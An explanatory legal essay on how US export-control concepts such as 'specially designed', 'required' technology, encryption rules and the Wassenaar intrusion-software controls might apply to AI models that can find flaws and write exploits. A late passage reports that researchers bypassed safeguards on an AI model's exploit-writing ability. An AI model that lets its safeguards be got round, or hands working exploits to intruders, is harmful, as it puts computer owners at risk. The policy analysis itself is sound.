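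BIS received 31 comments on its proposal. Most commenters considered it an improvement on an earlier draft, but many complained that it was complex and ambiguous. Some argued that the phrase already had a natural meaning. Two cited the minutes of a 1975 meeting of COCOM, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls, as support for limiting the phrase to items with one exclusive use. BIS answered that COCOM had ceased to exist in 1994 and that such a limit would not protect national security.

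The draft had covered parts "necessary" for a controlled product to function as designed, and companies asked whether anti-lock brakes or airbags were necessary to a military vehicle. BIS replaced "necessary" with the broader "for use in or with". Companies also warned that development records for decades-old parts might no longer be available. BIS replied that most such parts would by then be in ordinary products, so (b)(3) would release them. It conceded that the result was a "more aggressive control stance" than many companies had expected.

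The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected a request to use "peculiarly responsible" as the only test for parts because the phrase left "too much room for subjectivity", yet it remains the only test for end items. The agency's later *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* puts the definition into yes-or-no questions, but exporters still have to decide what "peculiarly responsible" means to answer them. Two engineers can at least compare range and coding for a garage door opener, but they would have much less to compare in a neural network.

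### "Required" technology

In the EAR, technology is the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. It can be a blueprint, a formula or spoken advice. Entries usually limit control to "required" technology, meaning "only that portion" that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. The definition of "required" also applies to software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explains "required" with a hypothetical product X, which the list controls if it operates at 400 MHz or more. With production technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that operates at 399 MHz at most. Adding D and E lets the manufacturer make one that operates at 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" technology, so a company can export A, B and C without treating them as required for product X.

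"Required" is narrower here than in ordinary English. BIS starts with a set of technologies that yields an uncontrolled product, then looks at what the manufacturer must add to make a controlled one. Only those additions are required. A is not among them, although the manufacturer uses all five technologies to make the faster product and might be unable to make anything without A. This test works only if such a starting set exists and the additions are separate enough for a company to withhold them.

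Some entries have no performance figure. For an aircraft specially designed for military use, the controlled characteristic is the military use itself, so any technology used only to make the military version counts as "required", however minor. This approach could work for an AI model only if its developer had used some technique or information that serves the harmful version alone.

### Whether weights are software or technology

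The EAR defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. Weights do not fit this definition well, because they are numbers that a separate program reads and uses in its arithmetic. They look more like technology, whose listed forms include formulae, tables and models in the engineering sense.

But technology has to be information about some item, as blueprints are about an engine, and the weights are most of the model that they supposedly help someone use. People also treat weights like software. They load the file into a computer and run it, and a developer can edit the weights to change the model's behaviour, much as a programmer edits code to change a program's.

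BIS classified 4E091 as technology, as the E in the code shows. It may have gone further in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that if that action controlled the Anthropic models themselves, it was the first time Commerce had treated a model as controlled technology apart from its weights or source code.

Earlier controls on AI software avoided much of this difficulty because, as Cremean observes, they were narrow and aimed at niche products. In January 2020, for example, BIS introduced a control on certain software specially designed to train neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. Programmers had written that software for a recognisable job, so an exporter could compare its design with the control's wording.

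BIS has authority over a file whether it is labeled software or technology, because the EAR cover software, source code and non-public technical data, as Hoefer notes. The label can still determine whether the file escapes control. Paragraph (b) can release specially designed software, but it does not mention technology. The same weights could therefore qualify for the general-purpose release if labeled software and have no release if labeled technology.

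### The example model under both tests

Suppose BIS wrote an entry for AI products that find and exploit flaws in programs without human help and score at least 70 on a benchmark. The example model's weights score 60 on their own, 67 with the adapter, 66 with the harness and 75 with both. Treating all four parts as software for now, we can compare an entry that covers "specially designed" software with one that covers "required" software.

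| Part | "Specially designed" | "Required" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Outside | Outside, like A, B and C |
| Cybersecurity adapter | Inside under (a)(1), unless (b)(5) releases it | Inside, like D |
| Agent harness | Probably inside under (a)(1), unless (b)(3) releases it | Inside, like E |
| Safety classifier | Outside, because it does not raise the score | Outside |

The adapter can therefore fall inside an entry when the base model does not, because the company trained the adapter to find flaws and the product cannot reach 70 without it. The company could export the base model's weights without a licence and apply for one only for the additions, as a manufacturer could with D and E. That would be a real separation, but only until a foreign customer trained its own adapter.

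Paragraph (a)(2) would add little, even if the weights scored above 70 and were controlled. It covers software for use with a controlled commodity, and the EAR's definition of "commodity" excludes software and technology. An adapter or harness made for a controlled model would therefore fall outside (a)(2), unless the company sold the model as part of a controlled machine.

A harness resembles an accessory, which the EAR define as something that makes a product more useful but isn't needed for it to operate. BIS's examples are the grass bag and the canopy on a riding lawnmower. The model can likewise answer questions without a harness but do more with one. The resemblance makes no legal difference because (a)(2) treats accessories and software the same way.

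For the harness, release (b)(3) matters more. If an ordinary coding assistant already uses the same harness, the company can rely on that without proving what its programmers intended. If the programmers add a tool for taking control of remote machines, the harness has a new function and is no longer equivalent, like the fuel pump with the higher pressure. The "required" version of the entry has no such release, so it would cover even an ordinary harness whenever the harness took the product past 70.

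### How far the general-purpose release goes

Release (b)(5) seems to fit a general-purpose model. Suppose the weights scored 80 on their own, so (a)(1) covered them. The company's records might show that it trained the model on broad data for writing, translation and programming, with no special interest in computer intrusion.

But "general purpose" has an unusual meaning in (b)(5). It refers to software developed without knowledge that it was for use with a particular commodity, such as the F/A-18 fighter, or a type of commodity, such as aircraft. The phrase concerns the products that software goes into, not the tasks people use it for. The model could qualify even if its developer knew it could break into computers. The adapter might qualify too, because it finds flaws in programs of every kind.

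That would be a strange result, since the adapter is the part of the product closest to a dedicated hacking tool. Proof that the company trained the adapter for defenders would not help under (b)(4), which depends on whether the developer had ordinary products in mind as well as controlled ones.

BIS could argue that (b)(5) covers only things that go into other goods. It could also classify the whole product as an end item, which gets no releases. An end item can be a system ready for use, and the EAR define "system" broadly enough to include software that works together to perform a function. An exporter would answer that paragraph (b) lists software by name. The text supports both sides, even though the definition was meant to give different readers the same answer.

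BIS could avoid the dispute by leaving "specially designed" out of the entry and listing models by their measured ability. This would follow its 2013 advice about items too significant for their control to depend on a designer's intention. But the entry would then be a threshold, which raises the same difficulty of deciding which customers and uses it covers.

### When no portion is separate

An adapter is easy to identify while it is a separate file. The model computes with W + ΔW, where W is the original weights and ΔW is the adapter's changes to them. A developer can store the two separately or merge them permanently. If they are merged, customers receive one set of 500 billion numbers that behaves like the original pair, and they cannot see which part came from the adapter. The developer can still recover ΔW by subtracting W from the merged weights.

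Subtracting weights helps little when the ability comes from general training. Suppose a model's score rises from 69 to 71 during a week of ordinary training on text and code. The company could subtract the earlier weights from the later ones, but the difference would be spread across most of the model's 500 billion weights. The same changes might have made the model better at translation and bookkeeping. Anthropic says Mythos Preview acquired its hacking skill through general training.

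An official applying "that portion" to such a model would have two bad choices. Treating all the weights as the required portion would extend the control to everything the model does and leave the word "only" with no effect. Treating none of them as required, because they all serve other tasks too, would leave a model well above the limit uncontrolled.

The EAR partly support the stricter reading. Required technology may be "shared by different products", so D remains controlled even if it also has a lawful use. But in BIS's example, someone has already identified D. Researchers have tried several methods of finding a particular ability inside a model's weights and removing it. Unless they can do this, the official cannot control anything smaller than the full set of weights.

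"Specially designed" avoids this difficulty because (a)(1) applies to the item as a whole. An official would need to know only that development gave the file its hacking ability, not where in the file that ability was located. However, a licence for the file would also restrict its use for translation.

"Required" is better suited to information about how to train a model, which is technology in the usual sense. Suppose a company's standard method produces a model that scores 60. The company then adds a collection of working exploits and a simulated network on which the model can practise intrusions, and the score rises to 75. Those additions are like D and E, and the company can withhold them while sharing the rest of its method. But if the improvement came from more computing power and better general data, the company would have nothing specific to hacking to withhold.

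Training data can also fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* argues that a dataset may be controlled technical data if it reflects the performance specifications of listed weapons, because classification depends on the information, not the file type. That reasoning would work for a file of missile test results, but it would be harder to apply to model weights trained on the file, since the weights may not contain the results in any readable form.

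### A model's answers as controlled technology

A model that no control-list entry covers can still give an answer containing controlled technology. If a foreign customer asks how to raise product X from 399 to 400 MHz, and the model correctly explains D and E, the explanation has the content of required technology. Restrictions on the model's weights do not solve this problem. Just Security argued in 2025 that the most advanced models could probably already generate information controlled under both the EAR and ITAR.

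The EAR exclude published information, so a company can let its model repeat a textbook. A harder case is a model that combines published facts into a working method that nobody has published. The company's engineers might not know the method or that the model could produce it. Just Security adds that an AI service produces new text on demand, sometimes for people whose identity the company does not know.

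It is also unclear when the export would happen. A new customer has access only to answers that do not exist yet. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that BIS has said such "potential access" is not a release of technology. On this view, opening an account exports nothing, though a later answer might. In June 2026, however, BIS treated giving access to a model as an export, a position that Mayer Brown calls novel. If access is the export, the company needs a licence before the customer types anything; otherwise, it has to classify each answer before sending it.

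One advantage of controlling a model's answers instead of its weights is that the company does not have to find D and E inside the model. It can allow answers that explain A, B and C and block any that explain D or E, but doing this quickly is difficult. Under release (b)(1), three government departments must agree before a doubtful part is released from control, while an online service has seconds to decide about a paragraph that no expert has seen.

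Most answers to the code-fixing request would raise no issue under these technology controls. A patch for an online shop is not information for making or using a listed item, although a patch for missile guidance software might be. The result depends on what the code is for, not on whether the customer owns it. If the answer includes a working exploit, the separate entries on intrusion software, which also use "specially designed", may matter more.

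Controls on answers can also hinder the people who test models for dangerous knowledge. Under ITAR, "technical data" covers any information required to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article, and defence articles include certain biological agents. According to Lawfare, ITAR requires permission for almost any transfer of such data to a foreign person, whereas the EAR offer more exceptions for allied countries. A company with foreign nationals on its testing team may therefore need government permission before the team can discuss, even informally, how a model could help someone weaponise anthrax.

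## Exemptions for lawful functions: encryption and intrusion software

Some export controls broadly define a technical act, such as scrambling data or making a program run an outsider's instructions, and then exempt lawful functions that depend on it. Governments have long controlled encryption this way. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement applied the same approach to hacking tools, and security researchers complained that the definition covered much of their work.

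### One calculation, two legal results

Governments restrict exports of encryption because it can keep their intelligence agencies from reading messages. The American rules are in Category 5, Part 2 of the Commerce Control List, mainly in ECCN 5A002 for equipment and 5D002 for software. They apply to "cryptography for data confidentiality". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptography for Data Confidentiality*, that term takes in every cryptographic function except these:

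- authentication, which checks the identity of a person or device
- digital signatures, and related ways of proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it
- copy protection
- encryption for entertainment, mass broadcasting or medical records
- handling the keys for any of these functions

The exempt functions can use the same mathematics as the controlled ones. In RSA, a widely used system from 1977, each user publishes two numbers and keeps a third secret. Suppose the public numbers are 33 and 3, and the secret one is 7. To encrypt the message 4 for this user, a stranger calculates 4^3 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The user calculates 31^7 and divides by 33, which leaves the original message, 4, as the remainder. To sign the message 4, the user calculates 4^7, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check the signature by calculating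 16^3 and dividing by 33, which again leaves 4.

Real keys have hundreds of digits and real systems add other steps, but encrypting and signing both still consist of raising a number to a power and keeping a remainder. A product that does this to hide messages can fall under 5A002, but one that only signs them does not. The distinction makes sense because a signature hides nothing from an intelligence agency. The encryption used for films and medical records does hide its contents, but the drafters exempted those particular uses regardless of what the encryption could do elsewhere.

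Authentication can also be used to keep a message secret. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, showed in 1998 that a sender can transmit every bit of a message twice, once as 0 and once as 1, and attach a valid authentication code only to the true version. The recipient uses the key to identify and discard the false bits, but an eavesdropper cannot tell which they are. The method greatly increases the amount of data to send, and it never became a common way of hiding messages. The exemption for authentication works well enough because ordinary encryption is much more convenient.

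The entry also covers only encryption above a certain strength: keys longer than 56 bits where both sides share one secret key, with equivalent limits for other systems, such as 512 bits for RSA. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and by 1998 a purpose-built machine could search them all in days. Ordinary apps now use keys of 128 or 256 bits, so the limit excludes very little, and the exemptions mostly determine what is controlled.

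### What a product is mainly for

Almost any product that connects to the internet now encrypts something. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore added a note to Category 5, Part 2, in its rule *Encryption Export Controls* (2010). The note exempted products whose encryption only supported another primary function, unless that function was computing, communications, networking or information security. Wassenaar members rewrote the category in 2016, partly to remove double negatives. The American entry now lists the primary functions that bring a product under control, but BIS says this did not change the note's scope.

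The Bureau of Industry and Security describes a product's primary function as its obvious or main purpose, or the function that is not there to support other functions. Its *5A002 a.1-a.5* gives examples. A vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda is outside the 5A002 entry because its purpose is to sell drinks. A child's laptop that connects only to a reading site is also outside, but a general-purpose laptop is covered because its main function is general computing.

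A product can also be controlled because of one of its components. The maker of an exercise bike with a built-in web browser has to check whether the browser would be controlled if sold separately, even though the bike is not mainly a communications device. In BIS's example, the browser would not be controlled because it qualifies for the mass-market release.

That release covers products that the public can buy freely and install without much help from the seller, and whose encryption users cannot easily change. These products move to ECCN 5A992 or 5D992 and, as Learn Export Compliance explains, generally need no licence except for embargoed destinations and other special cases. The exporter may still have to file a classification request or a report.

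Here is how the steps apply to two phone apps that use the same 256-bit encryption:

| Question | Banking app | Messaging app |
|---|---|---|
| Does it encrypt for secrecy? | Yes, for account details. Login checks and payment signatures are exempt | Yes, for the messages |
| Is the key longer than 56 bits? | Yes | Yes |
| Is its primary function on the list? | No, it is banking | Yes, it is communications |
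| Is it a mass-market product? | No need to ask | Yes, if anyone can download it from an app store |
| Result | Outside 5D002 | 5D992, usually with no licence |

BIS draws the same contrast between a chat app and an app that lets a car repair shop's customers talk to their mechanic. A comparison by the law firm Akin Gump also lists banking among the specific products the encryption rules exempt. If a bank added a chat service between its customers, it would have to consider that service separately, as with the browser on the bike. A messaging app built for one foreign ministry would not qualify for the mass-market release and would stay in 5D002. Its exporter would need a licence or License Exception ENC, which permits many encryption exports subject to conditions.

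The test works because the supporting encryption has a narrow function, so it is of little use to criminals. A criminal could hide a message in the reference line of a bank transfer, but a messaging app would work better, and the vending machine would not help him.

### The 2013 definition of intrusion software

The hacking controls were written with products such as FinFisher in mind. According to Just Security, FinFisher's parent company marketed it to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware through flaws in how computers update their software. The Wassenaar members wanted to restrict such products without restricting the exchange of information about software flaws.

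They began by defining "intrusion software". A developer must have specially designed or modified the software to escape a device's monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat its protective countermeasures. The software must also do at least one of two things:

- take data from the device, or change data on it
- change the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside

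A program normally runs its own instructions in the order its code sets. An attacker who finds the right flaw can send data that makes the program jump to the attacker's instructions instead. Code that takes advantage of a flaw is called an exploit. Modern operating systems have countermeasures against such attacks, such as placing parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, so a working exploit usually has to defeat those too.

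The definition of intrusion software excludes several kinds of software that behave in similar ways. Programmers use debuggers to find mistakes by stopping a running program and changing what it does next. Hypervisors run several virtual computers on one machine and intervene in how each operates. The definition also excludes copy-protection software and tools for reverse engineering, which means working out how finished software functions. Software that a manufacturer, administrator or user installs to track or recover a device is excluded too, though it may hide from a thief for the same reason that spyware hides from its victim.

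These exclusions name types of product, so a new kind of defensive tool isn't excluded until someone adds it. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* found it unclear why the experts had explicitly excluded debuggers but not security research tools.

### Controlling the launcher and freeing the exploit

The Wassenaar members controlled the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. In the American numbering, the controlled items are ECCN 4A005 for equipment and 4D004 for software. Another entry, 4E001.c, covers technology for developing intrusion software.

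A British official explained the choice not to control intrusion software itself in slides published as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Each piece of intrusion software is different, and under such a control, a traveller who carried an infected laptop across a border might have violated export rules without knowing it. The control would also have made it harder for researchers to send each other samples of malicious code.

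The slides list penetration-testing software and commercial malware kits for police forces as examples of controlled items. Penetration testers attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Malware samples, flaw reports submitted for a reward and open-source penetration-testing tools are not controlled. A paid attack tool can need a licence when a free tool with similar functions does not, because anyone can already download the free one.

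The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) treat a program as intrusion software if it breaks into a device and also delivers further intrusion software, which leaves it outside export-control entry 4D004. Spyware that installs more spyware can therefore escape 4D004, even though that entry covers the tools used to launch it. The State Department's weapons rules may still apply to military exploits.

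### The objections to the 2015 American proposal

In May 2015, BIS proposed to put the controls into American law. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS would have refused licences by default for any item with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. BIS could also have required applicants to hand over the relevant source code.

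The proposed controls explicitly covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on flaws and how to exploit them. BIS received almost 300 comments. Many commenters objected that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that legitimate transactions would need too many licences, and that the control on technology could cripple research.

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argued that the definition of intrusion software confused a technique with one of its uses. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, intercepts and changes a program's normal execution, and developers use it to debug, monitor and patch software. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself by changing the execution path of Windows.

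Those examples fit the part of the definition about execution paths better than the part about evasion. Detours is a general tool, and it is less obvious that Microsoft specially designed it to defeat countermeasures. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, answers that the evasion requirement does little to narrow the definition, because exploits that fail to defeat current protections have almost no practical value. That is a good answer for exploits, which researchers need to study in working form, but it is weaker evidence that the definition covers ordinary programming libraries.

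Bratus's stronger objection is to the word "standard", because no one can tell from code alone which execution path is the standard one. A feature that a program uses once in ten years may be a mistake or deliberate. Telling which requires knowing what the developers intended, and they may have forgotten or be wrong about what their program does. A definition meant to avoid questions of intent therefore depends on the intent of whoever wrote the flawed program. A patch also changes the execution path by adding instructions from outside, and defenders often have to bypass malicious software's protections to remove it.

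Access Now reached the opposite conclusion in a review that drew on documents about existing products. It found the new controls narrowly tailored to technologies whose only purpose is surveillance. That description may fit FinFisher, but it is hard to reconcile with the official examples, which include penetration-testing software that companies buy to learn whether an intruder could get into their own networks.

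Bratus and Capelis's group proposed controlling exfiltration, the secret transfer of data out of a computer, instead of intrusion. Their definition would cover software designed to transmit data it did not create without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. It would include spyware and exclude most exploits. But it would also exclude tools built for sabotage, and BIS says it controls these items partly because someone could use them to disrupt or degrade a network.

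ECCN 5A001.j, a companion entry from 2013, received far fewer complaints. It covers systems that tap a national or large regional internet network, but only if they also analyse the traffic, extract and index its contents, search for individuals by details such as a name or street address, and map who knows whom. Some exporters still found the entry complicated, but it describes a recognisable surveillance product, whereas "intrusion software" describes techniques that both defenders and attackers use.

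### The exemptions of 2017

After reading the comments, the US government renegotiated with the other Wassenaar members. They agreed on three changes in December 2017, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). One made the entries refer to "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating it or communicating with it. A researcher may need to communicate with captured malware to study it, but commanding a network of infected machines is closer to what spyware operators do. Another change excluded products designed only to provide basic software updates.

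The most important change exempted two activities from the technology control. "Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both exemptions depend on the recipient and the purpose, whereas the earlier exclusions for debuggers and copy protection depend on the type of software, so anyone may receive it for any purpose.

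BIS's examples of recipients who can qualify include network administrators, software developers, security teams and organisations that run bug bounty programmes. A customer does not qualify merely by wanting to become better at security. Training can qualify if it helps defenders find and repair weaknesses, but not if it is meant to help a foreign organisation conduct attacks.

### License Exception ACE

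The United States added the revised controls to its rules in October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. BIS also created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send the listed hacking and surveillance items to most customers without applying for a licence. The current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, sorts customers by country and type. The table gives a simplified version of the rules for hacking tools. Group D contains countries that raise security concerns for the United States, and its subgroups D:1 and D:5 face stricter rules.

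| Customer | Does ACE allow the export? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country such as Cuba or Iran, in groups E:1 and E:2 | No |
| A government body of a Group D country, such as China or Israel | No, with narrow exceptions for police and national incident-response teams in a few of these countries, including Israel |
| A private customer in a D:1 or D:5 country, such as China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the customer is a US subsidiary, bank, insurer or civil health provider |
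| A private customer anywhere else | Yes |

Exporters also cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on an information system without its owner's permission. This restriction applies even when the customer is in a friendly country. It distinguishes a penetration tester from an intruder more directly than the technical definition does, because both may use identical tools but only the tester has permission.

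The definition of a government customer is broad enough to include a telephone company in which a state holds at least 25 percent of the voting shares, and anyone acting on a government's behalf. BIS gives the example of an American security professional who trains the incident-response staff of a corporate partner in a D:1 country. ACE covers the training until officials from that country, or technical consultants who work for them, join the class. The trainer then needs a licence to release controlled items to them.

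### Whether the exemptions answered the objections

The exemptions dealt well with the private reporting of flaws. In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that many researchers report a flaw to a software company that repairs it without publishing the details, and asked whether such reports would need a licence. BIS had said that a researcher could send the company working exploit code, but also that information on preparing an exploit for delivery was controlled. BIS later made clear that a researcher can send a foreign company both the exploit and the accompanying information, as long as the purpose is to resolve the flaw.

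ACE also removed most of the licensing burden on sales to private customers in friendly countries. The 2021 rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. Comment counts are a crude measure, but the drop suggests that most of the organised opposition had gone.

The exemptions still gave some researchers reason to complain. Commenters told BIS that they often share information about flaws for purposes other than repairing a particular one, such as learning how a class of attacks works. The exemptions exclude these exchanges because the recipient is not responsible for a repair. BIS refused to widen the exemptions, replying in the Federal Register (2022) that much of this information, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics or of which products have flaws, had never been controlled. That reply does not cover discussions of how to make a new exploit work.

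BIS also refused to drop the rule on people acting for governments. One company warned that it would have to check a researcher's government ties before talking to him. BIS accepted this burden because an intermediary could otherwise obtain tools for a Group D government. The exemption for disclosure leaves a related gap, because an American who properly reports a flaw to a Chinese company may also be informing the Chinese state. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to tell the government about flaws in their products within two days of learning of them.

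The exemptions left the definition of "intrusion software" unchanged, so Bratus's objection to "standard execution path" still applies. Microsoft called the definition the main problem with the control and wanted members to replace or heavily revise it. The activity exemptions make the definition less harmful, because defenders who share information to fix a software flaw no longer have to decide whether the definition covers what they share.

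### When a hacking tool also uses encryption

Much penetration-testing software encrypts its traffic or cracks passwords, so it could fall under both the encryption and the intrusion software rules. BIS gives priority to the encryption entries as long as the encryption is present and usable. Exporters of a tool classified under 5D002 then use License Exception ENC instead of ACE.

ENC is less restrictive than ACE for some buyers. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security summary, ENC allows exports of network penetration tools to private customers almost everywhere outside embargoed countries after a 30-day wait. Under ACE, a private buyer in China would have to be disclosing a flaw, responding to an incident or in one of the favoured groups. Adding encryption to an attack tool could therefore make it easier to sell.

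In 2022 BIS addressed part of this problem by adding ACE's restriction on use without the owner's permission to ENC, to stop sellers from evading ACE by adding encryption to their tools. But it did not add ACE's other limits on private customers. Whether a tool includes encryption affects its classification but is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

### What a primary-function test does with a general-purpose model

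The service around the example model encrypts customers' traffic, as nearly all online services do, but the weights themselves encrypt nothing when the model answers a question. Suppose the company also sells the product for customers to install themselves, with 256-bit encryption for the source code it stores. Whether the product is exempt from the encryption controls then depends on what BIS considers the product's primary function to be.

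A version limited to bookkeeping would resemble the child's laptop and fall outside the entry. A version sold for security work would probably fall inside, since BIS counts network vulnerability and penetration testing as information security. The ordinary version has no single purpose, like a general-purpose laptop, whose primary function BIS considers to be general computing. By the same reasoning, the ordinary version would fall inside the entry because it processes information of every kind. If the company sold it to the public, the mass-market release might move it to 5D992.

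This result concerns the product's encryption, not its ability to break into computers. A lawmaker might still copy the test and exempt any model whose ability to write exploits only supports another primary function. The company would argue that its model mainly helps people write and repair programs, and that knowledge of exploits supports this. If officials agreed, the model would be exempt however good it was at attacking computers. Treating it like the laptop and controlling it because it is general-purpose would cover harmless models too.

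A primary-function exemption is reasonable when the product confines the risky function to its lawful job. The vending machine does this with encryption, since a buyer cannot easily make it encrypt his private messages. But a customer of the example model can ask for an exploit directly, without wanting any of the repairs that exploit-writing is supposed to support. A general-purpose model does not confine a risky function to its lawful job unless something else limits what customers can get from it.

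### Whether a model that writes exploits is a controlled tool

ECCN 4D004 seems to cover such a model, because it controls software "specially designed or modified" for generating intrusion software. Bratus and Capelis's group warned that the 2013 controls would cover automatic exploit generation, a research method in which software finds flaws and writes exploits to show which flaws most urgently need repair. A capable model can do this on request.

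As with other "specially designed" entries, the test is whether development gave the model properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled function, not only whether the model can write an exploit. The example model learned to write exploits largely as it learned to write other programs. BIS could argue that whatever training produced this skill is enough. The company would reply that a property that also lets the model write payroll software is not peculiar to exploits. The company has the better argument, because BIS's reading could also cover compilers, the ordinary tools that turn source code into working programs, including exploits.

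The words "or modified" make the adapter more likely than the weights to fall under the entry. An adapter trained only to spot flaws does not generate intrusion software, but if the company also trained it on exploits that defeat current countermeasures, it modifies the model for the purpose in the entry. Calling the adapter an update would not exempt it. Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items* explains that software comes under 4D004 if an upgrade gives it the ability to generate, command or deliver intrusion software.

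An agent harness that runs tests on a private copy of the customer's program is only weakly connected to the intrusion software entry. A harness that sends exploits to other machines and then directs the code running there does what a commercial penetration-testing product does. If that harness also encrypts its connections, the finished product will probably fall under the encryption entries instead. The safety classifier performs none of the listed functions.

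Whether something counts as intrusion software also depends on what the model produces. An exploit that takes over a fully protected machine usually counts, but a small test that crashes a program might not, because it can expose a flaw without defeating any countermeasure.

Under the two-step structure, the exploit in a model's answer is not controlled, but an explanation of how to develop it may be controlled technology. For a human researcher, this distinguishes sharing an exploit from teaching someone to develop one. A model can do both in one answer, and can write another exploit for the next customer. The drafters assumed that the product worth controlling was a specialised toolkit, and they left its outputs uncontrolled because there were so many.

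### The request to fix the code

When a model is asked to fix code, most of its answer needs no exemption. BIS says information about the discovery of a flaw is not controlled, and a patch is not a tool for generating or delivering intrusion software. The exemption matters if the answer also explains how to develop an exploit that gets past the program's protections.

Suppose the 990 honest customers maintain the code they submit and want to repair it. They are responsible for the repair, so an explanation sent to them should count as vulnerability disclosure. The 10 intruders are not responsible for the repair and do not want to fix the flaw, so the exemption does not cover explanations sent to them, even if the model gives everyone the same answer. Unlike a threshold or a design test, this exemption sets the legal limit at the point where the harm begins.

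The company may still be unable to tell whether a customer's purpose is lawful. The disclosure exemption does not cover an intruder in France who poses as an engineer, but ACE would normally allow the company to export the explanation to a private customer there unless it knew or had reason to know of the planned misuse. This rule gives the company a reason to investigate suspicious requests, but it does not help the company identify the 10 intruders.

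Some honest customers also fall outside the disclosure exemption. An independent researcher might ask the model to examine another company's program, planning to report any flaw later. The model's explanation first goes to the researcher, who is not responsible for repairing the program. In a friendly country, the researcher can rely on ACE instead. A private researcher in China would have to show that his work was part of a disclosure to someone who could fix the program, and BIS might disagree.

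For an online model, these questions may not arise. Under BIS's 2022 guidance, running penetration-testing software for a foreign client from a server in the United States is not an export of that software. On that reasoning, the example model could work on a foreign customer's code without anyone exporting the model, although a controlled explanation in its answer could still be an export of technology. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models instead treated access as an export. According to Mayer Brown (2026), they followed concerns that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on the models' ability to find zero-day flaws and write working exploits. The Commerce Department imposed the controls through an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for named exports. The letter covered even Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, whereas ACE permits a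 company to share listed hacking tools with most foreign employees who do not work for a restricted government.

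## Primary-purpose tests, from wiretap devices to AI image generators

The encryption rules exempt some products because of their primary function. Criminal and copyright laws more often use a similar idea to ban tools based on what they are mainly for. A tool's power matters little under these laws, so a weak device made for crime can be illegal while a far more capable one made for general use remains legal to sell.

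### Devices for secret listening

In 1968 Congress made it a crime to make, possess, sell or ship a device whose design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications (18 U.S.C. 2512). The offender must know, or have reason to know, that the device fits this description. Phone companies and government contractors are exempt when doing their normal work.

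The Senate committee behind the law said the ban would cover a microphone hidden in a fountain pen or a transmitter disguised as a martini olive. It would not cover the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although these can also pick up private conversations. The main difference is the disguise, which a sports broadcaster doesn't need. As with the gun mount, a law can restrict it without hindering ordinary users.

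Modifying a lawful device can also make it illegal. Unmodified satellite television descramblers were ordinary household products, but in *United States v. Herring* (1993), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that the ban covered descramblers the defendant had modified to show pay channels without a subscription.

Prosecutors have used the ban against software too. Hammad Akbar, whose company sold a phone app called StealthGenie, pleaded guilty in 2014 and was fined $500,000. Once a buyer had installed the app on a phone, it secretly copied calls and messages. Prosecutors said the business plan's target market was people who suspected their partners of cheating. An app for monitoring a child's phone might collect much of the same data, so the secrecy and the sales plan mattered more than the technical functions.

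The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* explains that the law separately bans publishing advertisements that promote any device for secret interception. A shop can therefore sell an ordinary voice recorder but cannot advertise it as a way to bug a spouse.

### Tools that break digital locks

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, it is illegal to supply tools that get around the digital locks on copyrighted works. The relevant section, 17 U.S.C. 1201, gives three alternative grounds, and a copyright owner needs to prove only one:

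- **Design:** the tool is "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" a lock.
- **Other uses:** it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention.
- **Marketing:** the supplier markets it for use in circumvention.

The design ground decided the case of DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption from DVDs. Film studios sued people who had published it online. The defendants said its developers wrote it to play DVDs on Linux computers, for which no licensed player existed. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled this motive irrelevant because the program was designed to remove the encryption. An appeals court upheld the ruling the next year. Under this ground, a lawful final aim does not protect a tool that achieves it by circumventing technical protection.

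Adobe's document program Acrobat fared better in *Agfa Monotype v. Adobe* (2005). Two font companies complained that Acrobat 5.0 let people embed fonts in editable documents despite markers in the font files that restricted this. A federal judge in Illinois held that the markers were not effective locks. He also found that Acrobat had many other commercially significant uses, and that Adobe had neither designed nor marketed it to get around the markers.

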